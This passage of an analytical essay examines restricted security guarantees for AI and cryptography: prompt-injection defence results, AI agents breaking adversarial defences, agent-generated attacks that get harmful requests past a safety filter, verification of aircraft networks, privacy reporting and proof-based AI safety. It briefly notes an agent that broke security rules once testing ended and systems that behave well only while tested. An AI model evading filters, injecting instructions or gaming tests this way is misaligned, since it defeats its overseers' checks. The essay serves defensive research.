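Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who learns only whether each attempt succeeded and gets six rounds to improve the attack. They chose ten defences to represent three general approaches, and tested them on AI agents doing simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The table gives some of the results for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

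| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions, with a language model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack but only about halved the adaptive attacker's average success rate. With PIGuard, the adaptive attacker succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

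Defences that limit the agent's actions generally did better than filters. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use, let 7.7% of the adaptive attacks through. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and block outside text from triggering sensitive actions, so rewording an attack doesn't help if the rules are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models tested it also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work the most. Ma and several of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

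*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares proved and measured protection within one system. The system has a boundary proved to prevent outside text from authorising an action, and several measured defences meant to keep the model from following injected instructions. When the attacker adapted, the measured defences' success rate fell from 94% to 87%, but no attack crossed the boundary. The adaptive tests included only 12 attempts to authorise an action. Twelve failed attempts are consistent with a breach rate of up to 22%, so confidence in the boundary has to come mainly from the proof.

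### Why 42 of 44 is not a general failure rate

Researchers often choose defences they expect to break, which would make the rate misleadingly high. This is less of a problem for the 2017 and 2018 studies, because they covered whole groups of papers rather than individually chosen targets. But these groups were small. If the nine defences from 2018 were a random sample of similar ones, breaking seven would be consistent with a true rate from 40% to 97%.

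The four studies aren't independent. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all of them, and David Wagner and Florian Tramèr each worked on two. The studies therefore show what a small group of highly skilled attackers can do, and other attackers may break fewer defences.

Publication habits also affect the record of broken defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that the field doesn't usually treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Researchers tend to publish attacks that identify a new weakness and break many defences that share it. Once they have found a weakness, they will naturally look for defences that have it.

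Failed attacks probably get published even less often, partly because they are hard to interpret. One exception is *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which reports preliminary tests of a defence that limits an agent's actions. The fixed attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. An adaptive attacker can always reuse a fixed attack, so the lower rate suggests either chance or a poor adaptive attack. The low adaptive rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a better attacker would also fail.

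Other effects hide failures. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty published defences for image classifiers that later researchers showed to be ineffective, but they also searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might propose such a defence. Most of these have probably never had a published re-evaluation. Many would probably fail, but we can't tell how many from the ones researchers chose to attack.

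Cryptography has a more complete record, because public competitions publish their entries and invite people to break them. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 183 designs from four NIST competitions, including essentially every entry that didn't win. Practical attacks are known against 47 of them, or about a quarter. Leaving out most of the winners raises this rate a little, but undiscovered flaws in entries that attracted little attention may lower it.

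Nobody seems to have measured an unbiased failure rate for AI defences, whether or not the defences come with proofs. That would require attacking a random sample of defences with equal effort and publishing every result, including the failed attacks.

### How proved guarantees have failed

The table sorts twelve known failures of proved guarantees into attacks from outside the class, failures inside it, and theorems about the wrong property.

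| Guarantee | What happened | Kind of failure | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear erasure | Neural networks recovered the erased attributes | Outside the class | He and colleagues |
| Linear erasure | An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still learn about the chest tube | Wrong property | He and colleagues |
| Certified radius | Large, shadow-like changes gave wrong labels with certificates of their own | Outside the class | Ghiasi and colleagues |
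| Certified radius | A classifier that always gives the same answer gets a certificate for every input | Wrong property | Cullen and colleagues |
| Certified radius | Rounding errors made some radii too large | Inside the class | Jin and colleagues |
| Verified neural network | A malicious designer used rounding to fool the verifier | Inside the class | Szász and colleagues |
| Private training | A coding error made the noise too small | Inside the class | Tramèr and colleagues (2022) |
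| Private training | Developers shuffled the data, but the proof assumed random sampling | Inside the class | Chua and colleagues |
| Limit on failures during a test | An agent broke rules after it had passed | Outside the class | Singh |
| Kyber encryption | The time taken by divisions revealed secret keys | Outside the class | Bernstein and colleagues |
| SIKE encryption | The problem it relied on was easy to solve | Inside the class | Castryck and Decru |
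| KINDI encryption | The published security proof contained an error | Inside the class | Fluri and colleagues |

In six of the twelve cases, the guarantee failed against attackers inside the class. In four of those six, the running system differed from the one in the proof. SIKE failed because of a false assumption, and KINDI is the only case in which the published proof was wrong. An AI model found that error, which Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported before.

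This list is small and hand-picked, so it isn't evidence that half of all failures happen inside the class. It shows that all three kinds occur, and that a correct theorem gives little protection if the software doesn't match it. The cases also differ greatly in severity. SIKE lost essentially all its security, while most of the rounding attacks on certified radii worked only at the very edge of the radius.

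We shouldn't assume from the record of broken defences that proved ones fail just as often. When a designer's only evidence is a set of failed attacks, a better attack can overturn the whole claim. If a defence has a correct proof and the software matches it, an attacker has to use an attack outside the class the proof covers. That may be easy, as it is for anyone who can train a neural network on erased embeddings, but the user can at least find out in advance what the attacker would need.

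### AI agents that break defences

The studies above depended on scarce experts, but AI agents can now do some of this work. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents break published defences for image classifiers. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a set limit. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

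*AutoAdvExBench* contains implementations of real defences, 51 in all from 46 papers, and 24 simpler defences written as exercises. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences, and the cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 depending on the model. In the conference version four months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. A group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises, counting a defence as broken if any agent succeeded. These are the newest scores available, and current models are much more capable than Opus 4.

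The 37% is also a poor estimate of how many defences are weak. The researchers chose defences for variety and for code they could still run. Some of the defences already had published attacks, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't help it much. The benchmark's version of a defence may also be simpler than the original, so breaking it doesn't prove that the original fails.

Surviving the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is strong either. In the March version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have, and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Those defences survived because their code was out of date, which is unlikely to protect them for long.

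Agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and let them write, test and revise new ones with a fixed amount of computing power. The best new method got 80% of a set of harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another new method succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning.

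These attacks require access to the target model's weights, so they don't apply directly to models that companies keep private. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning earlier methods, and agents did much worse without the library. This is still a serious problem for defenders, because every published attack gives the agents more to combine. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports similar gains from ordinary coding assistants, which read the code of three recent defences against prompt injection and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

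### Why "no known attack" goes out of date

The fact that nobody has broken a defence is strong evidence of security only if people have searched thoroughly for flaws. Suppose a defence has a flaw, and each independent search by an expert has a 2% chance of finding it. After 20 searches, there is still a 67% chance that nobody has found it. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, an attacker can run 200 searches for the same money and has about a 98% chance of finding the flaw. A clean record from the first 20 searches is then much less reassuring.

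A defender can use the same tools first. Twenty failed searches raise the odds that there is no such flaw by a factor of about 1.5, while 200 raise them by a factor of about 57. Real searches are less informative than this, because agents often try similar ideas. In *Claudini*, for example, the two best agents independently arrived at the same basic method. Still, a recent large automated search that finds no flaw is much stronger evidence than an old search by a few experts that found none.

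A good security record can quickly lose its value. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model found a weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The discovery cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

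CryptanalysisBench includes 142 designs for which Fluri and colleagues could find no published practical attack. In July 2026, the five models they tested each broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength. A program confirmed every break by running the attack against fresh secret keys. However, some breaks exploited gaps in a design's specification, and many of the designs had received little attention, so the figures are a better guide to the value of "no known attack" for obscure schemes than for heavily studied ones.

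A sound proof doesn't go out of date in this way. No improvement in AI will let a linear probe recover a concept, under a convex loss, from embeddings whose class averages are equal. A correct privacy budget also holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But the number of real attackers who stay inside the class can change. If AI agents make it easy for anyone to build a nonlinear probe, a linear guarantee will protect against fewer people.

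The reductions behind cryptographic guarantees are theorems, so they remain valid, but searches that need less computation can undermine the belief that the underlying problems are hard.

People can also be wrong about whether a proof is sound, as happened with KINDI. Cheap AI review will probably expose more such errors and show that some published guarantees were never true. Proofs that a computer has checked step by step should hold up much better, but someone still has to check that the software people run is the software the proof covers.

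## When a restricted guarantee should change a deployment decision

Anyone who has a restricted guarantee still has to decide whether it makes a system safe enough to use. That depends on how many real attacks fall inside the class. If q is the share of attempts that do, then

overall success ≤ q × b + (1 − q) × s

where b is the proved bound and s is the attackers' success rate outside the class.

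Suppose a guarantee ensures that attempts inside the restricted class succeed at most 1% of the time, while attempts outside it succeed 80% of the time. If nine attempts in ten are inside the class, at most 8.9% of all attempts succeed. If attackers learn about the defence and only one attempt in ten stays inside, up to 72.1% succeed, even though the guarantee still holds.

| Share of attempts inside the class | Total with a proved bound of 1% | Total with a proved bound of 0.1% |
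|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With q at 0.9, a proof ten times as strong hardly reduces the total, while raising q to 0.99 cuts it by about four fifths. Developers usually estimate s from tests, which can miss the best attacks, so a cautious developer can set s to 100%. The total at q = 0.9 is then 10.9%.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on who chooses q. If attackers choose it and attacks outside the class are no harder for them, they will use whatever works best, and the 1% bound is almost irrelevant. The bound can justify deployment if something prevents attackers from leaving the class.

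### Physical limits on an aircraft's inputs

Some systems take only a few measurements as input, each with a natural range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype neural networks of this kind for ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks meant to replace the table need less than three megabytes.

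Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The inputs have limits, because aircraft can fly only so fast and the system doesn't need to act on intruders more than about 60,000 feet away. A proof over the whole range of inputs would therefore cover every encounter the system has to handle, whether the intruder's pilot is careless or malicious.

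Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested for one property ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers only intruders that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, when the unmanned aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

The proof has to handle 300 ReLU units in each network. A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive, and outputs that input; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. Reluplex starts with values that may be inconsistent, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units it has had to repair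 repeatedly. It also calculates limits on each unit's value, which can show that the unit must be on or must be off. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Other properties gave mixed results. For a distant, slow intruder, Katz and colleagues proved a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" in 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network gave advice its designers had ruled out, and the designers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs aren't completely rigorous.

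Physical limits settle q here, but the property covers only a single piece of advice, and a collision depends on a whole sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movement. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They then worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, to see whether any could follow from a normal starting position.

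The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran proved safety for every intruder speed in the system's range when the aircraft using the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and for one pair of fixed, much lower speeds. Both proofs cover only a modified system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before consulting the networks. With the original networks, they found a near-collision when the aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second.

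Random testing would probably have missed this case. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower. These results concern an early prototype, not aircraft in service. They show that keeping every input inside the class isn't enough if the proof covers the wrong property.

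### Access rules, fixed readers and accidents

A developer can also limit attackers by controlling what they can reach. Modi and colleagues point out that if a trainer calculates all the gradients in-house and publishes only the final model, attackers can only plant examples and study that model. This excludes attackers who set gradients directly, against whom the paper's filter did badly. In some settings, researchers have also proved much stronger privacy against attackers who see only the final model, so the same practice can allow a smaller bound on privacy loss.

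Such a rule has to hold for as long as the data is sensitive. If someone steals the intermediate versions of the model five years later, the thief falls outside the restricted class. Some projects can't adopt the rule because they let phones or hospitals compute gradients on their own data.

An organisation that keeps its embeddings private can choose which models use them. For example, an employer could erase gender from job applicants' embeddings and allow only one linear classifier to use them. It should fix that classifier's weights as well as its type, because refitting removed most of the fairness gain in the biography experiment.

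An organization that releases data publicly can't control which models people use on it. He et al. assume that whoever receives a hospital's X-ray embeddings may use any kind of model, so a guarantee that covers only linear models shouldn't persuade the hospital to publish them. The hospital also can't take the embeddings back later, whereas a company whose encryption weakens can at least replace the keys that protect future messages.

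Accidents are the easiest threats to keep inside a class, because they don't respond to the defence, even when its limits are published. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. An engineer can design for loads up to some limit and use weather and traffic records to estimate how often real loads will exceed it.

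Backups are also more valuable against accidents than against attackers. If a car has two obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Dust on a camera is unlikely to affect a radar too. But an attacker who knows about both detectors can look for an object that fools both, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

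Even accidental threats can change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. A safety record from the first year might then be a poor guide to the third year, even though nobody is trying to cause a crash.

### What a guarantee is good for when attackers can leave the class

A restricted guarantee can still help when nothing confines attackers to the class. A certificate rules out a whole family of attacks, as Cullen and colleagues note, so testers can spend more time on other attacks. If a certificate already covers small changes to pixels, a team with 100 days for testing can spend most of them on rotations, stickers and altered scenes. The team should keep a few days for attacks inside the class, because a software error can make the guarantee false.

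The guarantee may also make attacks more expensive. Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000 to a thief, and attacks outside the class work 80% of the time. Each attempt then gains the thief $800 on average, so a thief interested only in money will give up if an attempt costs more than that. This is a good reason to use a guarantee when attacks outside the class require rare equipment or physical access, but a poor one for linear erasure, where an attacker only has to train a small neural network.

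Developers can also use proofs to compare versions of a system. After retraining the ACAS Xu networks, they could rerun the same checks to see which properties no longer hold. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any of the five numbers could alter the advice, but a change of 0.05 could. If the proven limit for a new version were only 0.01, the developers would know that it was less robust at that input, even if nobody ever attacked the system. The comparison works only if they use the same method each time, since a looser proof can also give a smaller number.

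### Costs, and the risk to other safeguards

Guarantees can reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation. According to Modi and colleagues, the best private training on CIFAR-10 around 2022 gave 60% accuracy with an epsilon of about 1, compared with over 99% without privacy. Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours for the proofs about a distant, slow intruder on 41 networks, and 50 hours to check one property of a single network. These networks are tiny by current standards, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

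Suppose a filter handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Without a guarantee, 900 of the attacks are inside the class and succeed 60% of the time, and the other 100 succeed 80% of the time, so 620 succeed in total. A guarantee that at most 1% of attacks inside the class succeed lowers the total to at most about 89. If it also makes the filter wrong about an extra 2% of ordinary requests, it adds roughly 20,000 errors. The guarantee is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 38 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is likely if the attack empties a bank account and the error delays a payment by an hour, but unlikely if the attack only produces a rude message.

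This calculation assumes that attackers don't react. If 800 of the 900 attacks inside the class move outside it, about 721 of the 1,000 succeed, more than before the guarantee. The number can rise only if attackers weren't already using their best method. But people often use the first attack that works, and they have a reason to look for another when a defence blocks it.

A guarantee could also lead people to drop other safeguards, as Cullen and colleagues warn. There seems to be no study of whether teams with certified systems do less testing or monitoring than others. The history of ACAS Xu is weak evidence for a related effect. Bak and Tran observe that most research on verifying its neural networks dealt with single pieces of advice, although the system is meant to prevent collisions. Researchers apparently concentrated on what they could prove. That doesn't show that an airline would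 do the same, and the designers of some proof-based systems explicitly plan to monitor them as well.

A developer can reduce this risk by letting a guarantee replace an existing safeguard only when the guarantee covers the same attackers and harm as the safeguard.

### A guarantee inside a safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want to require developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to make one, just as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict standards. They also want the case to include numbers, so that society can set limits on how often harm of a given size may occur.

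A proof can support one step of the argument, but the other steps need their own evidence. The published work on ACAS Xu is enough to sketch a short case that the prototype prevents head-on collisions.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and head-on | Proof by Katz and colleagues | Holds, apart from possible rounding errors |
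| The aircraft runs the networks that they verified | A check of the installed software | Needed for each aircraft |
| Real head-on encounters are within the ranges in the proof | Flight records and limits on speed | Only partly true, since the proof starts at 1,500 feet and high speeds |
| Following the advice prevents a collision | Analysis by Bak and Tran | False for the prototype in general |

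A reviewer who looked only at the first row could easily approve an unsafe system. Katz and colleagues knew about the gap in the last row and suggested that later work check whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

The third row is the premise that real cases lie in the class. When the threat is a person, the row should read "real attackers stay inside the class", and this premise is often the weakest step. Records of past attacks are poor evidence for it because attackers can change their methods. It is better to show what keeps them inside the class, such as a physical limit or an access rule, and to report what happened when testers tried to get around it.

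The formula at the start of this section also applies when reviewers doubt that premise. Suppose they are 90% sure an access rule will hold and expect attacks to succeed 80% of the time if it doesn't. With a proved bound of 1%, the estimated chance that an attack succeeds is at most 8.9%. Better evidence about the access rule would lower this figure much more than a better theorem.

The premise also has to stay true after approval. Singh showed that an attacker can wait until testing ends, so a safety case that relies on tests should specify who will continue monitoring and who can withdraw approval.

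Outsiders also need a way to check the argument. Ammann directs a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann discussed a case where a company gives a regulator a safety case containing a proof. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. The company might also want to keep some details secret, which would make checking harder.

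AI companies' own assessments in 2026 covered far more than any one theorem could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices relate to new rules in California and the European Union. It covers catastrophic and other "systemic" risks from models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, from models used only inside the company, where the concern is that someone or something will get around human oversight. A small certified radius or a linear erasure proof could support one claim in such an assessment, for example about a particular filter, but it couldn't show that a capable model has no way around its supervisors, because nobody has a complete list of the methods the model might use.

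### Should proofs come first?

Some researchers believe that very powerful AI systems should have mathematical guarantees before anyone deploys them. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. This guarantee is restricted, and the world model determines much of the class of adversaries it covers.

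Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that trying to stop a superintelligent adversary isn't enough. Tegmark wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, however intelligent.

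A proof based on physical law would be the strongest way to confine attackers to a restricted class. But a proof can apply only to a description of a machine, and real machines have properties that descriptions leave out. Timing attacks on encryption, for example, exploited how long computations took, without breaking any physical law.

Few of these researchers expect to verify a large language model directly. Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that this is unlikely to be practical, and proposes a gatekeeper instead in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so this could work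 even if nobody understands or trusts the AI.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. One proposal would require laboratories to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls this wildly beyond current science, because biologists still don't know what much of our genetic material does. Omohundro replies that a safety board could list approved sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to stop the machine from making anything else.

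That is a good answer, but it makes the guarantee much narrower. The proof would show that every sequence is on the list, and the board would have to use its ordinary judgement to establish that the list is safe. Researchers who needed a new sequence would have to wait for approval. The gatekeeper would also have to control every machine an attacker could use.

The world model is just as controversial. Ammann argues that it can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a proof allows for every temperature below 50, it holds whether the true value is 20 or 45. But a model loose enough to never be wrong may be too loose to support a useful proof, a problem that also affects interval bounds for neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that such models can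 be both correct and informative for these systems. Human psychology is probably the hardest case for the approach. Another commenter asks how anyone could write a model of it, which a proof that an AI won't manipulate people would seem to need.

Monitoring is still useful with these guarantees because they hold only while the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, but that would be true only of an unconditional one. Ammann proposes comparing the model's predictions with what happens and, if they disagree, shutting the system down or switching to a simpler backup. This checks whether events are still inside the class the guarantee covers, which no proof about the model can establish.

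Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates often use examples from narrow, well-understood fields to show that proofs are feasible, then argue that proofs are necessary because of powerful AI in the open world. This complaint is harder to answer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is similarly sceptical that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI will arrive soon.

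The best practical evidence comes from a narrow field. HACMS, a US military research programme, used mathematically verified software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that the components held up against sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Unlike a general-purpose AI assistant, an operating system's core is small, and programmers can state precisely what it should do.

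ARIA's programme has since moved towards this kind of problem. It began in 2024 in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had made cybersecurity its first priority. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general proof tools, because ordinary models were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, suggested a verified firewall as its leading demonstration. The firewall would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment now often communicates over the internet.

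AI is making proofs easier to produce, which helps the advocates' case. But as Ammann acknowledges, when machines do more of the proving, people have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. A developer can't use a better theorem prover to check whether real attackers fit the model. The case for requiring a proof before deployment is strong when a small component controls the only route to something dangerous and its job is easy to define. A firewall fits this description well if all outside traffic has to pass through it, though it doesn't protect against an infected laptop that an engineer brings into the control room.

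## How to state a restricted guarantee honestly

The people who decide whether to deploy a system usually read a summary of its guarantee instead of the theorem, and a summary can easily overstate it. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that differential privacy will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. No useful privacy budget (epsilon) supports that promise. Even with an epsilon of 1, an attacker who starts from even odds can become 73% sure that a particular record is in the database.

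### Guidance on privacy claims

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice on how to judge such guarantees. The December 2023 draft, by Near and Darais, arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. Epsilon and the protected unit are at the top, the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the software are in the middle, and the threat model, access to the raw data and the way the organisation collects it are at the bottom. Each part depends on those below it, so epsilon gives no protection if a thief copies the raw data.

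The draft warns that two guarantees with the same epsilon and delta aren't directly comparable if one protects a person and the other protects a single purchase. It describes an epsilon of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that the higher values don't always protect people in practice.

Near and Darais meant the draft as a first step towards a standard that auditors could use to certify systems, so that people who don't understand epsilon could rely on the certificate. The 2025 version is still a set of guidelines.

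Another proposal is a public register of organisations' privacy budgets and the reasons for them, which Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan suggested in *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019). According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), the register is meant to help organisations learn from one another, let outsiders oversee them, and put pressure on those that use differential privacy only for show.

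Several registers followed. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, started a list of deployments in 2021. Oblivious, a privacy start-up, began a more systematic register in 2024 and developed it with OpenDP, a software project at Harvard. In September 2025, NIST proposed hosting that register (*Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*). According to OpenDP's *References and resources*, the group was still revising its plan in March 2026, and a timeline by Howarth, a NIST scientist, put the launch at about August.

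Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype registry of 21 deployments with three tiers of detail. The first tier requires only basic facts, such as who published the data and what it is for. The second adds epsilon, delta, the protected unit and who handles the raw data. The third adds how the developers implemented the method, how they added up the privacy losses and why they made their choices.

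The tiers make registration easier, but a second-tier entry can look complete and still leave out implementation details, the most common source of trouble. Implementation faults include the coding error that made the noise 4,096 times too small and the use of shuffled batches with a proof for randomly sampled ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that such details can undermine the theoretical guarantee. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic complaint in *We Need a Standard*, that registers don't always label the protected unit clearly.

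The Department of Commerce, which NIST belongs to, issued the June order that bans statistical noise at two US statistical agencies. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening, such as reporting ages in wider bands, the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures as a last resort. Dwork (2026) warns in *An American privacy emergency* of less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Coarsening doesn't normally come with an epsilon, so these agencies would have no privacy budget to register.

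### Guidance on robustness claims

The best-known advice on testing robustness is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. They ask designers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defence with full knowledge of how it works, and release the code so that others can try to attack it too.

They also suggest checks on the attack. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works. The preliminary test in which an adaptive attack on an AI agent did worse than a fixed one would fail a check of this kind.

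A report should describe its adaptive attacks in enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the designers tried to break their own defence. Saying that they tried such attacks isn't enough, because in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had all done so.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest thing to a formal standard for neural networks. Its second part, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods for proving robustness. It doesn't set a minimum radius, so a developer could follow it carefully and still end up with a guarantee whose radius is too small to matter.

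### Seven things to report

The failures described so far suggest a short list of what a report should include.

1. The adversary class, in words the user understands. A hospital manager may not know what a linear probe is, but can understand that anyone who trains a small neural network is outside the class. Such an attacker could still recover the attributes erased from the face embeddings.
2. The property. The proofs about ACAS Xu covered single pieces of advice, not whether following the advice prevents collisions.
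3. The number and what it means. An epsilon of 17.14 sounds modest, but it lets one person's record make an output about 28 million times as likely. For a test, the report should include the number of trials, since even 300 without a miss support only a miss rate below about 1%.
4. The data or inputs on which the guarantee holds. LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new photographs, linear probes did slightly better than chance.
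5. Any difference between the system in the proof and the one people use. Developers who shuffled their data claimed an epsilon of 1 from a proof for random sampling, and an audit found at least 3.46.
6. The strongest attack tried outside the class, and its result. A certified radius gives no hint that shadow-like changes fooled a certified classifier on every picture for which it gave an answer.
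7. What would make the developer withdraw the claim. Singh's banking agent passed 48 tests and then, with an intervention, broke a security rule in half of its tasks. The report should state what failure rate would end the approval and who is checking.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) shows that some of a guarantee's limits can be stated briefly. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a partner called Theorem. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error. The claim covers single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a set size.

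Those two limits add only a few words, and an engineer can tell from them that a multithreaded program needs separate evidence. The claim is also specific about the property, which matters because a program that never has a memory error can still give the wrong answer. "Claude has proved 123 libraries secure" would be shorter but much too strong.

### Measured numbers that look like proved ones

The third item on the list is easy to get wrong when a measured number has the same name as a proved one. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's tool for privacy audits. In their example, the researchers attacked an image classifier they had trained in the ordinary way. To guess whether a picture was in the training data, the attacker trains similar models and compares their outputs with the target's.

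The version of this attack that needs less compute uses only comparison models that weren't trained on the picture, and it gave a measured epsilon of 1.11. The measured epsilon rose to 2.37 in the stronger version, where some of the comparison models were trained on the picture. The classifier has no proved bound on epsilon, because its training added no noise. But someone who saw "epsilon 1.11" beside the proved epsilon of 2 for Google's VaultGemma could easily conclude that the unprotected classifier was the more private model.

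The measured value also depends on small choices. When Melis and colleagues tried another attack with two settings of one parameter, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.76 with one and 0.70 with the other. In one of the tool's methods, the final "empirical epsilon" is the upper end of such an interval. A cautious developer may sensibly act on that figure, but a strict lower bound on leakage would use the lower end. A report should state whether an epsilon is proved or measured and, if measured, name the attack and explain how the developers calculated the figure.

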